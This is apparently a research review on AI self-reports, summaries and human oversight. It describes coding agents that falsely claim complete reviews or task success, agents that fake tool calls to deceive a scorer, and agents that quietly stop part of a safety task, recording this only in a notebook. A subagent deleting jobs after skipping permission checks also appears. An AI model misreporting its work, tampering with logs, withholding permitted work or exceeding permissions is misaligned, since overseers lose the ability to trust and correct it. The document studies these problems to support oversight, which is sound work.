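With Opus's 150-token summary, Gemma translated 43% of the new phrases correctly. With all 100 examples and no summary, it translated 40% correctly, a difference within the margin of error. With both, it reached 50%, and adding the summary to the examples helped in 39 of the 48 languages. Two control summaries, one by Opus about the wrong language and one that Gemma wrote itself, did no better than the glossary alone, so the benefit came from what Opus had inferred about that particular language.

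A few lines can therefore replace a much longer record for a less able reader, at least when a compact set of rules generates the record. But the summary gave Gemma only part of Opus's ability. Gemma got 43% of the phrases right, while Opus got 99% right working directly from the examples.

Sonnet's results are more worrying for oversight. It translated 93% of phrases correctly when it had the examples, but its best summary helped Gemma only about as much as 15 examples did. In the language with the *donu-* prefix, Sonnet's summary gave the wrong word order and described the prefix as a singular marker. A model can apparently learn a pattern well enough to use it and still describe it badly, so an operator can't assume that a system's explanations are reliable because its answers are usually right.

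| Summariser | Worth of its best summary to Gemma | Best length for translating | Fall in accuracy with longer summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | about 100 examples | 150 tokens | 6.8 points |
| Sonnet 4.6 | about 15 examples | 200 tokens | 8.2 points |
| Haiku 4.5 | fewer than 10 examples | 200 tokens | 4.2 points |

When space was short, the summarisers first put the same rules in fewer words. Below 150 tokens they began to drop rules, and Opus was best at keeping the ones that covered the most examples. That is the right choice for average accuracy, but it leaves out the exceptions. The stronger models also found more of the exceptions in the first place.

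Gemma did better with Opus's summary than with the complete rulebook that the researchers had used to create the language. The advantage came from the wording, not from leaving out rules that Gemma would misapply, because Gemma still did better with Opus's version when the researchers cut the rulebook down to the rules in Opus's summary. This is mildly reassuring, because a summariser that helps its reader most by leaving out exceptions would be dangerous in safety research, where an exception may be the most important finding.

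#### Checking a translation with a summary

Qwen, the weaker of the two readers, translated no better with any of the summaries than with the glossary alone, and even with all 100 examples it reached only 19%. But with Opus's 150-token summary, it judged 64% of proposed translations correctly, compared with 51% with the glossary and 50% for guessing. Gemma judged up to 77% correctly with a summary, more than with the 100 examples or the full rulebook.

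So a reader can sometimes check work it could not have done, as human oversight of a more capable system would require. But the checking is only modestly accurate. If each model were equally likely to misjudge right and wrong translations, Qwen's 64% accuracy would correspond to a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.72, and Gemma's 77% to about 1.48. Given 1,000 answers of which 50 were wrong, a checker like Qwen would catch 32 of the wrong answers and reject 342 correct ones.

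The best length also depended on the task. Gemma's translations got worse once summaries were longer than 150 or 200 tokens, while its accuracy at checking rose until about 300 tokens and then stopped improving. The researchers think the longer summaries mostly stated the same rules in more words, which made them harder for Gemma to apply.

That hurts translation more, probably because a translator has to get every rule right at once. If a phrase involves five rules and the reader applies each correctly 85% of the time, the whole phrase comes out right 44% of the time. If wordier instructions lower the rate for each rule to 82%, the rate for the whole phrase falls to 37%, a drop about as large as the ones in the table. In the checking test, each wrong translation used the right vocabulary and broke exactly one rule. A reader could reject it by noticing that violation, so a fuller explanation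 of the rule may have helped more than the extra text hurt. If this holds for people, someone who has to act on a summary needs a shorter one than someone who has to check the work.

#### When the examples conflict

The researchers also scrambled the word order in some of the examples. Opus often stopped stating a word order when the evidence conflicted, but Sonnet kept stating one even when half the examples were wrong.

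Holding back is clearly better than asserting a false rule, but how the summariser holds back matters. When half the examples of the language with the *donu-* prefix were corrupted, Opus wrote that subject, object and verb could come in any order, and told the reader to find the object by its prefix. This advice was useful because the corruption had not affected the prefix. But the language had a fixed word order, and a reader would wrongly conclude that it was free. In fact, the examples disagreed and something was wrong with them. An operator overseeing research would want to know about the disagreement.

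When the researchers told Opus that its reader held a false belief about the grammar, it corrected the belief in 44 of 48 languages. But when they told it that the reader already knew a rule, it left the rule out in only 2 of 48, even though omitting it would have made room for something new.

#### From models to people

The readers in this experiment were language models, and people may do better or worse. A human expert has background knowledge and could ask the summariser questions, which the researchers did not allow for. Such knowledge doesn't help with an invented language, so they think their results may understate how much a reader could get from a summary of real research. In *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (2026), readers found an AI-simplified version easier to understand in 73 of 92 judgments. But the study measured readers' preferences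 rather than what they could do with the text, and the simplified versions sometimes lost technical precision.

The invented languages were also simpler than real research. The corrupted examples contradicted one another, so the conflict was visible, but errors in real research often agree with one another because they share a cause. Real findings may be too difficult to explain briefly, and even the best summary of 10,000 papers could be very long.

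The most important assumption is that the summariser was not *scheming*, meaning secretly working against the people who rely on it. The researchers say that summarisation does not help if the summariser is scheming. The qualities that made Opus's summaries useful, such as good selection and wording suited to the reader, would also make a deliberately misleading summary more effective.

The experiment suggests a way to test a summary without trusting the summariser. The operator can hold back part of the original record and see whether a reader with only the summary can predict it. This would expose a summary that is wrong about common cases. The test is much weaker for rare cases, because a rule that matters in one phrase out of a hundred has about a two-in-three chance of not affecting any of the 40 test phrases.

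## Whether an agent's report matches the work it did

When a coding agent finishes a task, it summarizes its own work, whereas the summaries of invented languages described material that someone else had supplied. The developer often decides from this *self-report* whether to accept the result. A self-report has to leave out most of the work. Studies from the autumn of 2026 found that self-reports also often contain false statements, which makes the omissions matter more.

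### Plan, log and self-report

In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) distinguish three records that a coding agent leaves. The *stated plan* is what the agent announces it will do, in prose or in a task list. The *execution log* lists the tool calls it made, such as opening a file, editing it or running a command. The *self-report* is its final message to the user.

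The agent writes the plan and the self-report, but the software around it logs each call as it happens, so the log doesn't depend on what the agent reports. If the agent reports that it ran the tests, the operator can look in the log for the command that runs them.

This independence holds only while the agent can't write to the log. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) cites an investigation by the evaluation organisation METR into agents that hacked the AI company Hugging Face while trying to game a test. The agents expected the scorer to inspect their transcripts and tried out ways to tamper with them. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts showed clear evidence of faked tool calls.

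### How much of the log a report mentions

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared the three records in SWE-chat, a public collection of 5,851 sessions in which real developers used coding agents. The sessions contain 355,942 tool calls. To compare prose with tool calls, they reduced everything to six types of action, such as reading, writing and running commands. They then measured *omission*, the share of logged actions that no claim in the report refers to:

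Omission = 1 − (logged actions that a claim refers to) / (all logged actions)

The average was 0.906, so a report mentioned about one action in eleven. This is mostly because reports were short relative to the sessions they described. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. The method matched each claim to at most one action, so a report with four claims could cover at most 7% of a 59-action log, however honest and well written it was.

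They also gave each report to a language model and asked it to reconstruct the types of action in the log. The reconstructions had an average F1 score of 0.20, where F1 combines how much of the reconstruction is right with how much of the log it covers. Length explains much of this low score too. A reconstruction that correctly listed only four of 59 actions would score 2 × 4 / (4 + 59), or 0.13, which is close to the median of 0.14.

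Nearly all reports leave out much of the agent's work, so a sparse report is only a weak sign that something went wrong. Omission was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code. The model could reconstruct about as much of the log when the agent abandoned its plan as when it followed the plan.

#### Drift towards the plan

Agents often depart from their plans, and on average they never carried out 27.7% of the steps they had announced. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich wanted to know whether the report then follows the log or the plan. They called their measure *repair*, because a report that follows the abandoned plan smooths over the departure:

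Repair = LCS(R, P) / |R| − LCS(R, L) / |R|

R, P and L are the sequences of actions in the report, plan and log. |R| is the number of actions in the report, and LCS is the length of the longest series of actions that two sequences share in the same order. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It reads two files, makes two edits and stops without running the tests, but reports reading, editing and testing. All three reported actions appear in the plan and only two appear in the log, so repair is 1 − 2/3, or 1/3. The score is positive when the report is closer to the plan and negative when it is closer to the log.

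In the 2,327 sessions with all three records, the median repair score was zero, so reports did not generally favour the plan. But the score rose with *divergence*, a measure of how far execution departed from the plan. Divergence is 1 − LCS(P, L) / |P|, which is zero when every planned step appears in the log in order and one when none appears. The predicted score was 0.77 higher at a divergence of one than at zero, and adjusting for the lengths of all three records made little difference.

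Part of this rise is built into the formulas. If the whole plan appears in the log in order, then any series of steps that the report shares with the plan is also in the log, and repair can't be above zero. The formulas don't force the scores to be positive when the agent has abandoned its plan, but the scores were still mostly positive. The reports probably do drift towards the plan, but less than the slope suggests.

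#### The check that failed

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to count unsupported claims. Simple rules matched claims that named a file or command, and a language model judged most of the rest. To test the model, they judged 99 of the claims it had judged by hand, without seeing its verdicts. The model had found support in the log for 67% of these claims, and the hand coding found it for 36%. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.185. In 37 cases only the model found support, and in seven only the human coder did.

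They therefore drew no conclusions from the model's overall figure of 35.3% of claims lacking support. They regard it as a lower bound because the model counted too many claims as supported. The same model helped match claims to actions for the omission measure, where accepting too many matches would make reports look more complete than they were.

In two of the hand-checked cases, the agent reported work it had not done. One agent reported that all tests passed, but the log showed only searches through the test files and no command that would run them. The other reported creating a pull request (a proposal to merge code changes) when it had only inspected an existing test run.

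### Reviews with unread files

Smyth and colleagues built OverclaimBench, a test that uses work where software can establish much of what the agent did. In each of its five tasks, an agent reviews a set of files. The tasks are to turn a software team's backlog into a planning brief, vet a collection of mathematical proofs, audit the security of a billing service, review an infrastructure configuration, and decide whether a payments service is ready to ship.

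The researchers did not break any tools or withhold any files, and the files for each task fit in every model's context window. The prompt asked the agent to report how it had scoped its review. An agent could therefore give an honest report either by reading everything or by admitting that it hadn't.

The study covered eight proprietary models, each run in its maker's command-line program, and four models with downloadable weights. Each model attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, which left 1,140 runs. A file counted as touched if even one line unique to that file appeared in the results of a tool call. Even by this very lenient standard, agents left at least one file untouched in 774 runs, or 67.9%. They read every line in only 19.3% of runs.

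Another language model then compared the agent's final message and any saved report with the list of untouched files. This was an easier task than the one that went wrong in the SWE-chat study, because software had already established which files the agent had touched. The judge sorted the incomplete runs into *admissions*, where the agent disclosed the gap, *omissions*, where it neither disclosed the gap nor claimed a complete review, and *explicit overclaims*, where it falsely claimed a complete review. Smyth and colleagues count both omissions and explicit overclaims as misleading.

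| Model | Incomplete runs | Admission | Omission | Explicit overclaim | Misleading share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 25 | 0 | 36 | 59% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 | 21 | 8 | 31 | 65% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60 | 20 | 5 | 35 | 67% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 | 13 | 1 | 39 | 75% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 | 20 | 54 | 8 | 76% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57 | 10 | 5 | 42 | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 | 13 | 14 | 48 | 83% |
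| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 6 | 12 | 22 | 85% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67 | 10 | 15 | 42 | 85% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 82 | 8 | 46 | 28 | 90% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 | 3 | 22 | 34 | 95% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 | 3 | 31 | 44 | 96% |
| All | 774 | 152 | 213 | 409 | 80% |

Grok-4.6 made the fewest explicit overclaims, but it usually didn't mention that its review was incomplete. Opus 5 always addressed coverage, but what it said was false in 36 of 61 incomplete reviews. Counting only explicit false claims would rank Grok far ahead of Opus, but Opus ranks first on the combined measure.

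An operator could learn little from an agent's claim to have reviewed everything. Agents made that claim falsely in 409 runs and touched every file in only 366. Even if all 366 of those reports claimed a complete review, fewer than half of such claims (366 of 775) would have been true.

#### Missed defects

The researchers planted between one and four defects in each task. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects, about 1.8 times the 32.4% missed by agents that had touched every file. Agents that left some files untouched and didn't mention it missed 42.0%.

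Agents that admitted they had not read everything did worst, missing 76.8% of defects. Reviews failed because of the unread material, not because of what the agent claimed about its reading. Agents reported 83.2% of defects when all the evidence had reached them, compared with 1.8% when some or all of it was missing. But an operator who reads an admission knows to look further, and a false claim of completeness removes that reason to look for the remaining defects.

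#### Subagents and system cards

An agent can hand parts of a job to *subagents*, helper agents that it starts itself. In a further 1,200 runs with six Claude and GPT models, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited subagents. Requiring subagents led to more complete reviews. But when a review was still incomplete, the agent failed to disclose this in its report in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. The Claude models failed to disclose incomplete reviews more often with subagents than without them.

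When an agent uses subagents, its final message is partly a summary of their reports on their own work. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic warns in its system card for Opus 5 (a developer's account of a model's tests and risks) that the model can pass on claims from subagents without verifying them. Anthropic's cards for the Claude 5 models also include scores for "false completion claims", and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours found in coding traffic.

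The developers know about the problem, but it has persisted after at least one attempt to fix it. OpenAI reported reducing false claims in o3 by training it on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still falsely claimed a complete review in 48.4% of their incomplete runs.

These rates come from demanding reviews and shouldn't be assumed to hold for every task. Simpler sets of files did not reliably produce the behaviour, so the researchers used larger ones, with evidence spread across connected files. They also developed the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models.

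### False claims in everyday coding sessions

In ordinary work the rate seems to be lower, though still high. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared the claims in 435 work reports, each from a different randomly chosen session, with the earlier conversation and tool records. They called a claim *unfaithful* if the records contradicted it or did not fully support it. Of the 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 57 contained three or more.

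These sessions also came from SWE-chat, so this study and Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's are not independent evidence about agents in general. Both mostly describe Claude Code, which accounts for 82.9% of the sessions in the release that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used.

To find out what kinds of false claims agents make, Yang and colleagues sorted a separate set of 339 claims into four categories, with some claims in more than one. The agent had admitted that each claim was wrong or unsupported after a user challenged it.

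| Category | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 69.3% | The agent reported "Done" after pushing its work to the wrong repository |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | The agent reported that a to-do list had grown from 6 items to 14, but it had grown to 10 |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | The agent blamed one audio component for a silence without isolating it as the cause |
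| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent reported that a fix was in a pull request that had merged before the fix existed |

Most of these agents had done real work. The one that reported "Done" had merged the changes, passed 225 tests and pushed the result. But it had pushed to the main repository, and the pull request followed a branch in a contributor's own copy of the project, so the push didn't update it. An operator who searched the log would have found the push, but that entry, like the valve light at Three Mile Island, showed only that a command had been sent. To check that the command had achieved its purpose, the operator also had to look at the pull request.

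The table covers only false claims that users caught. A user who restarts a server soon learns that a promised fix doesn't work, but nothing similar alerts them when an agent skips a file. Overstated success may therefore make up a larger share of these claims than of all false claims. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026), 73 experienced users rated various agent failures, including misreported actions. The failures they considered most severe were also the ones they considered hardest to notice. These ratings are opinions, not measurements of what people miss, but they fit the suspicion that the worst cases are underrepresented in users' reports.

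#### The cost of a false claim

After a user challenged a claim, resolving the problem took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and 12.71 minutes of recorded agent time. The median time was 5.57 minutes, but one case in ten took more than 32 minutes. These figures leave out the gaps in which the user was reading, thinking or testing, so they understate how long users spent on the problem. Resolving it often took more than correcting a sentence. In the case of the wrong repository, the agent had to find the right one, push the work again and check that the pull request had changed.

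#### Automatic detection

Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, which uses the model GPT-6 Astra to compare a report with the records that came before it. Their four categories guide what it looks for. On 2,356 claims from 409 reports, it caught 86.98% of the unfaithful claims, and 90.93% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. Its average F1 score across faithful and unfaithful claims was 93.06%, compared with 80.42% when the researchers simply asked the same model to find unfaithful claims.

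These figures imply that about 480 of the claims were unfaithful, and that the detector missed about 63 of them and raised about 42 false alarms. Its signal-detection sensitivity (d′) was about 3.1, compared with about 2.0 for the simple request.

FaithDetector did far better than the judge that failed its hand check on sessions from the same collection. The failed judge received a claim and a set of candidate actions, whereas FaithDetector received the complete report and the relevant records that preceded it. The two studies also used different rules for what counts as support. Yang and colleagues accepted a claim that installing a package had created a certain file, because installation normally creates it, while FaithDetector flagged the claim because nobody had confirmed that the file existed.

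FaithDetector's accuracy measures its agreement with the researchers' own annotations, and they left out claims they could not settle from the records. It also worked from those records, so an operator who has only the report can't run this check.

### Why brevity is not enough of an explanation

A short report has to omit most actions, which explains most of the omission in SWE-chat but not false claims. "I reviewed every file" is no shorter than "I reviewed some of the files", and an agent short of space can leave out a claim of completeness. In OverclaimBench, the prompt specifically asked about the scope of the review.

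Lack of space does not seem to explain the false claims. If it did, models that left out more should also make more false claims, but Opus 5 mentioned every gap and made 36 explicit overclaims, while Grok-4.6 left 54 gaps unmentioned and made only eight.

Shortening probably does cause some errors by removing qualifications. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, a command cut a code checker's output down to a line showing 236 files checked and no fixes applied. The agent reported "All clean", but the checker can print that line even when it has found errors, and a later check did find a formatting error. A careful report would have been a few words longer, but the agent could also have left out the verdict and reported only that the checker had run.

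These findings reveal little about whether agents intend to mislead. Smyth and colleagues deliberately defined overclaiming without reference to intent. An agent may have evidence against its claim in its context window and still not use it when writing the report. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also draw no conclusion about intent. They suggest that an agent may use its plan as an outline for the report, which would produce the drift towards the plan without any aim to mislead.

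In OverclaimBench, though, agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it. Honest miscounting is a poor explanation for this, because agents that had just lost track of a file or two would have made most of their false claims after nearly complete reviews. The agents could have been hiding how little they had read, or they could have learned to end every review with a claim of completeness. Smyth and colleagues suspect that training that rewards apparent success is the cause, but they did not test this. The faked tool calls in the Hugging Face incident are better evidence of deliberate deception, since those agents expected a scorer to read the transcripts.

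The reason for the inaccurate report makes little immediate difference to an operator deciding whether to release a payments service, because the files are unread either way. It matters more for predicting what the agent will do next. If the agent writes "complete" out of habit, its log will expose the error, but an agent trying to deceive may also tamper with the log.

### The unread notebook

In one case, the agents did write down what they were doing, but the people supervising them didn't read it. Anthropic reported the case in a risk report published in August 2026, and an outside commentary, *Anthropic's AI Risk Report*, also describes it. Several Claude agents shared a notebook while working on a safety experiment. Their task was to find training data that looked harmless to monitors but would make a model misbehave. The researchers followed the work mainly through automatic scores,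 the datasets the agents produced, and summaries.

One agent became uneasy about the task. It recognised that the research was legitimate, but decided to stop looking for new techniques and only refine existing ones. It recorded this decision in the notebook, and other agents read the entry and also limited themselves to refining existing techniques. The scores still looked normal. Three days later, someone noticed that progress was slower than expected, opened the notebook and found the explanation.

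The agents had stopped doing part of what the researchers asked, but they need not have said anything false. The scores measured the quality of the datasets, and refining old techniques still produced datasets that scored well, so the scores could not show that the search for new techniques had stopped. The notebook could show this, although the agents wrote it themselves, so it was not independent evidence, as a log is. An agent's own notes can be worth reading even when nobody should rely on them alone, particularly when they contain an admission.

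The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, considers the episode a failure of process, and perhaps also of trust, but not of alignment. He argues that the agents had some reason to hesitate over a task that could also serve harmful ends, but that an agent that is going to refuse should be free to do so openly. A refusal in the agents' messages to the researchers would have been much harder to miss than one in a shared file. The commentary also raises the more worrying possibility that future agents might hold back in the same way without writing down their reasons.

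ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) also describes an incident that happened outside Anthropic's automatic monitoring. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions caused the agent to start subagents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Staff found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the subagent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake, but it has no monitoring record to confirm this.

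## How operators read and rely on machine answers

How an operator reads a false or incomplete report largely determines whether it does harm. Human factors researchers studied this long before AI agents wrote reports, mostly with alarms, autopilots and computerised procedures. Three problems come up repeatedly in their work: automation bias, complacency and loss of situation awareness.

### Automation bias, complacency and situation awareness

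*Automation bias* is the tendency to use a machine's output in place of one's own search for evidence. For example, an operator may control the pressure in a methanol tank with an assistant that recommends valve settings. If the operator follows a recommendation to let in more nitrogen although the gauge shows that the pressure is already too high, this is an error of *commission*. In an error of *omission*, the pressure falls but the operator does nothing, because they take the absence of a message to mean that all is well.

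*Complacency* means checking automation less than its reliability justifies, usually after it has worked well for a long time. If an automatic controller has held a tank's pressure steady for months, an operator with other alarms to handle may stop looking at the pressure trend and miss a controller failure until an alarm sounds. Complacent operators may be willing to reject a wrong message, but they don't open the screen that would show it is wrong. Checking a reliable machine less often is sensible, so complacency is hard to recognise until something fails.

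*Situation awareness* is an operator's knowledge of the current state of the plant, what the readings mean together and what is likely to happen next. The crew at Three Mile Island could read the water level in the pressurizer but misunderstood what it meant. An operator who has lost track of the plant can't judge whether a message such as "pressure stable, no action needed" is correct, even if they read it carefully.

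In signal detection terms, automation bias shifts the operator's criterion towards accepting. Complacency and poor situation awareness reduce sensitivity, because the operator hasn't gathered the evidence needed to tell a right message from a wrong one, or can't interpret it. Warning operators to be more careful may correct the criterion but won't restore sensitivity.

### The dispute over degree of automation

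Designers can increase the *degree of automation* by giving the machine later stages of the work, or by giving the operator less say at any stage. An assistant that lists unusual readings has a low degree of automation. The degree is higher if the assistant names the faulty valve, and higher still if it also recommends a repair. At the highest degrees, the machine acts unless the operator objects, or acts without asking.

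The *lumberjack model*, named for the idea that taller trees fall harder, predicts that a higher degree of automation improves routine work and reduces workload, but leaves operators less aware of the situation and less able to cope when the automation fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, base the model on their meta-analysis of 18 experiments. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average correlation with the degree of automation was 0.51 for routine performance, −0.34 for performance after a failure and −0.29 for situation awareness. The awareness result was barely statistically significant.

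The harm was most likely to appear when automation moved from analysing information to selecting actions. If this holds for AI assistants, "the nitrogen supply has failed" is a safer message than "switch to the backup supply", because an operator who reads the first message still has to work out what to do.

Greg Jamieson of the University of Toronto and Gyrd Skraaning of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology doubt that the model applies to complex work. In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), a talk on how they lost faith in such models, they list simulator studies going back to 1997. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), they point out that only four of the 18 experiments tested people who were not students. Three of those four measured situation awareness, and none found that it changed with the degree of automation.

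They also question whether "degree of automation" is a useful quantity. Several airlines wrote policies that ranked cockpit automation in fixed levels, then dropped the ranking because pilots switch individual functions on and off in combinations that don't fit an ordered scale. An AI agent that summarises one document, recommends a change to another and edits a third doesn't fit one either.

#### The nuclear simulator experiment

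*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tested the lumberjack model with licensed crews in a full-scope nuclear simulator, which reproduces the control room and models the whole plant. The crews ran test procedures on the plant's pressure relief system, either by hand or with one of three degrees of support from a computerised procedure system. The same crews worked under different degrees of automation, in varied order. The researchers tested them with a valve that failed to close, much as one did at Three Mile Island.

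Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, the opposite of what the model predicts. The expected effects on workload and on handling the failure did not appear. The rise in awareness was large. In 2018, Jamieson and Skraaning reported a partial eta-squared of 0.30 for what was probably the same experiment, which means the degree of automation accounted for 30% of the variation in awareness that other factors in the analysis did not explain.

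The most serious of the five objections from Wickens and colleagues is that the fault was a stuck valve, while the procedure system kept working correctly. The lumberjack model is about failures of the automation itself, such as a procedure system that recommends a wrong step or doesn't mention that a valve is open. The working system gave crews good support for handling faults, so it is not surprising that it didn't make them worse at handling this one.

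They also object to measuring situation awareness by asking operators how important various plant readings were at a given moment. Someone can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. This objection seems right, since the crew at Three Mile Island made this kind of mistake. The measure may also partly reflect general knowledge of the plant.

The experiment had eight crews in each condition, and Wickens and colleagues doubt that this was enough to detect worse handling of failures. A simple comparison of two conditions across eight crews would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the average difference were about 1.2 times the standard deviation of the individual crews' differences. A smaller but still dangerous effect could easily be missed. The experiment also did not measure routine performance, so it could not test whether automation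 improves routine work at the expense of recovery from failures. Crews did report feeling more "out of the loop" with more automation, which fits the lumberjack model, but Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings little weight because performance had not changed.

*The Harder They Fall?* (2020) argued that the critique had misrepresented the original work, and it kept that work's sceptical conclusion. The argument has continued, partly over what should count as an automation failure.

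The experiment is good evidence that trained crews can use correct computerised procedures and still keep track of which readings matter, but it provides little evidence of what they do when the computer is wrong. The lumberjack model addresses that case, but most of its support comes from students doing laboratory tasks. Operators who read AI messages would most want evidence of how trained crews respond to computer errors, and neither source provides much of it.

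### Showing what the automation is doing

One proposed remedy is to show operators more of what the automation is doing. Slides published by NASA describe the lumberjack trade-off and say that this transparency can reduce the harm by supporting situation awareness.

Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, distinguish two nearly opposite meanings of "transparency", which they call seeing into and seeing through. Operators see into automation when the display shows its goals, activities and limits, and see through it when it works so smoothly in the background that they don't notice it. The Boeing 737 MAX had a see-through system, MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down automatically, and two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019. Skraaning and colleagues cite emails between the developers and the regulator as evidence that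 Boeing chose this design deliberately.

Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, tested transparency in the first sense in three experiments with licensed crews in full-scope nuclear simulators. In the first two, the displays showed the workings of automation that acts on individual parts of the plant. This included controllers, which hold a quantity such as pressure at a set value, and interlocks, which block an action until certain conditions are met, as well as automatic limits, protections and programs. The crews performed better when they could see these functions.

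In the third experiment, the automation took over the plant and carried out procedures, and separate displays represented it as an agent. This time the benefit did not appear. Skraaning and Jamieson concluded that designers should be cautious about applying the principle to automated agents.

The difference may come from what the operator can do with the information. If a pump won't start and the display shows which interlock is blocking it, the operator knows which condition to fix. An operator who sees an agent's current goal and next step knows what the agent is trying to do, but can't tell from that whether it is the right thing to do. But the third experiment also changed the crews' job from operating the plant to supervising an agent, so it is hard to tell whether the displays or the new role removed the benefit.

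Other work on agents has not settled this. The most ambitious design model, from US military research, predicts that operators will be more aware of the situation if they can see an agent's plans, reasons and expectations. Skraaning and colleagues reviewed the experiments on it and found that task performance improved only in some cases. Situation awareness rose slightly in one experiment and did not change in another, and several others did not report it. The displays also differed in what they showed at each supposed level of transparency, so the experiments did not all test the same thing. Designers of interfaces for reviewing AI agents therefore can't assume that the gains from showing an interlock will carry over.

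### The suggestion box in the formaldehyde plant

Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, studied short AI recommendations in a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol. Each of the 47 participants handled three faults, in sessions of 15 to 18 minutes. In two of the faults, the pressure in the methanol tank began to fall. In the third, a cooling problem threatened to overheat the reactor and set off a flood of alarms.

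Both groups had the same alarm list and on-screen procedures. One group also had an AI suggestion box, which showed the cause of a developing fault, sometimes before the first alarm, and gave a shortened procedure. If a step required adjusting a control, the box gave the exact value. Operators had to acknowledge each suggestion before following it, and the acknowledgement button blinked whenever the suggestion changed.

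The group with the box reacted and recovered faster, set off fewer alarms and followed the plant's guidelines more accurately. But the plant was no more likely to end up in a safe state, and the group without the box scored higher on overall performance. Eye tracking showed that people with the box looked more at its suggestions than at the full procedures.

They also reported less workload and had lower situation awareness. The paper's abstract reports an increase in awareness, but its results section reports a decrease on both measures. Among participants who had the box, those who followed its suggestions more closely tended to be more aware. Because the suggestions were good, this may just mean that capable participants both followed them and stayed aware.

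*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) reports later results from the same simulator, which give a clearer picture of performance. It compared four groups of 23 participants, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, and analysed 87 of the 92. The first group had a plain alarm system. The second also had alarm prioritisation, which filters out unimportant alarms. The third had on-screen procedures as well, and the fourth had all of this plus the AI suggestions. The third and fourth groups are apparently the ones from 2024, so this is a fuller analysis and not an independent replication.

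With AI suggestions, participants reacted to and recovered from both pressure faults faster, had fewer alarms and performed better overall. The AI helped least in the alarm flood, when an overloaded operator would most need help. The only significant difference there was that the group with AI acknowledged more alarms. Prioritising the alarms reduced errors in the flood, although people then set the cooling less accurately. That comparison involved 31 statistical tests, of which one or two would look significant by chance, so the result needs repeating.

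The group with AI also opened fewer procedures during the first fault. Amazu and colleagues see this as a sign of efficiency, and they may be right. But complacent operators would also open fewer procedures, and their logs would look the same as those of efficient operators as long as the AI's advice was right. Telling them apart would require cases where the advice was wrong, and the researchers treated the AI's recommendations as the best possible action.

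### Assistants that are always wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, November 2026) reports four experiments in which the advice was often deliberately wrong. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence. They got about half right. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser for up to five minutes each and answered again.

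The adviser was usually an AI model told to argue for a particular answer. Over the first four questions, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers measured how often participants switched to its answer. In some conditions, participants learned the correct answer after each conversation. The researchers warned all participants that the adviser might be wrong.

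The first two experiments had 123 and 128 psychology students, and the third had 420. The fourth compared AI advisers with human ones. Its 386 participants were adults recruited online, of whom 263 received advice and the rest gave it.

| Experiment and adviser | Feedback | Switched after four right answers | Switched after two right, two wrong | Switched after four wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
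| 1: AI conversation | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: AI conversation | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: AI conversation | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3: AI conversation | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 3: one-line AI hint | Yes | 25% | not tested | 6% |
| 3: one-line AI hint | No | 19% | not tested | 16% |
| 4: AI conversation | Yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |
| 4: human conversation | Yes | 51% | 45% | not tested |

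Without feedback, an AI that had been wrong four times in a row was as persuasive as one that had been right four times. The small differences in the no-feedback rows are within the margin of error. With feedback, people learned to rely less on the inaccurate AI, though they could have reduced their reliance further. When there are only two answers, an AI that is always wrong is as informative as one that is always right, because the reader can choose the other answer. Yet 61% of the students in the first experiment still switched to the inaccurate AI's answer.

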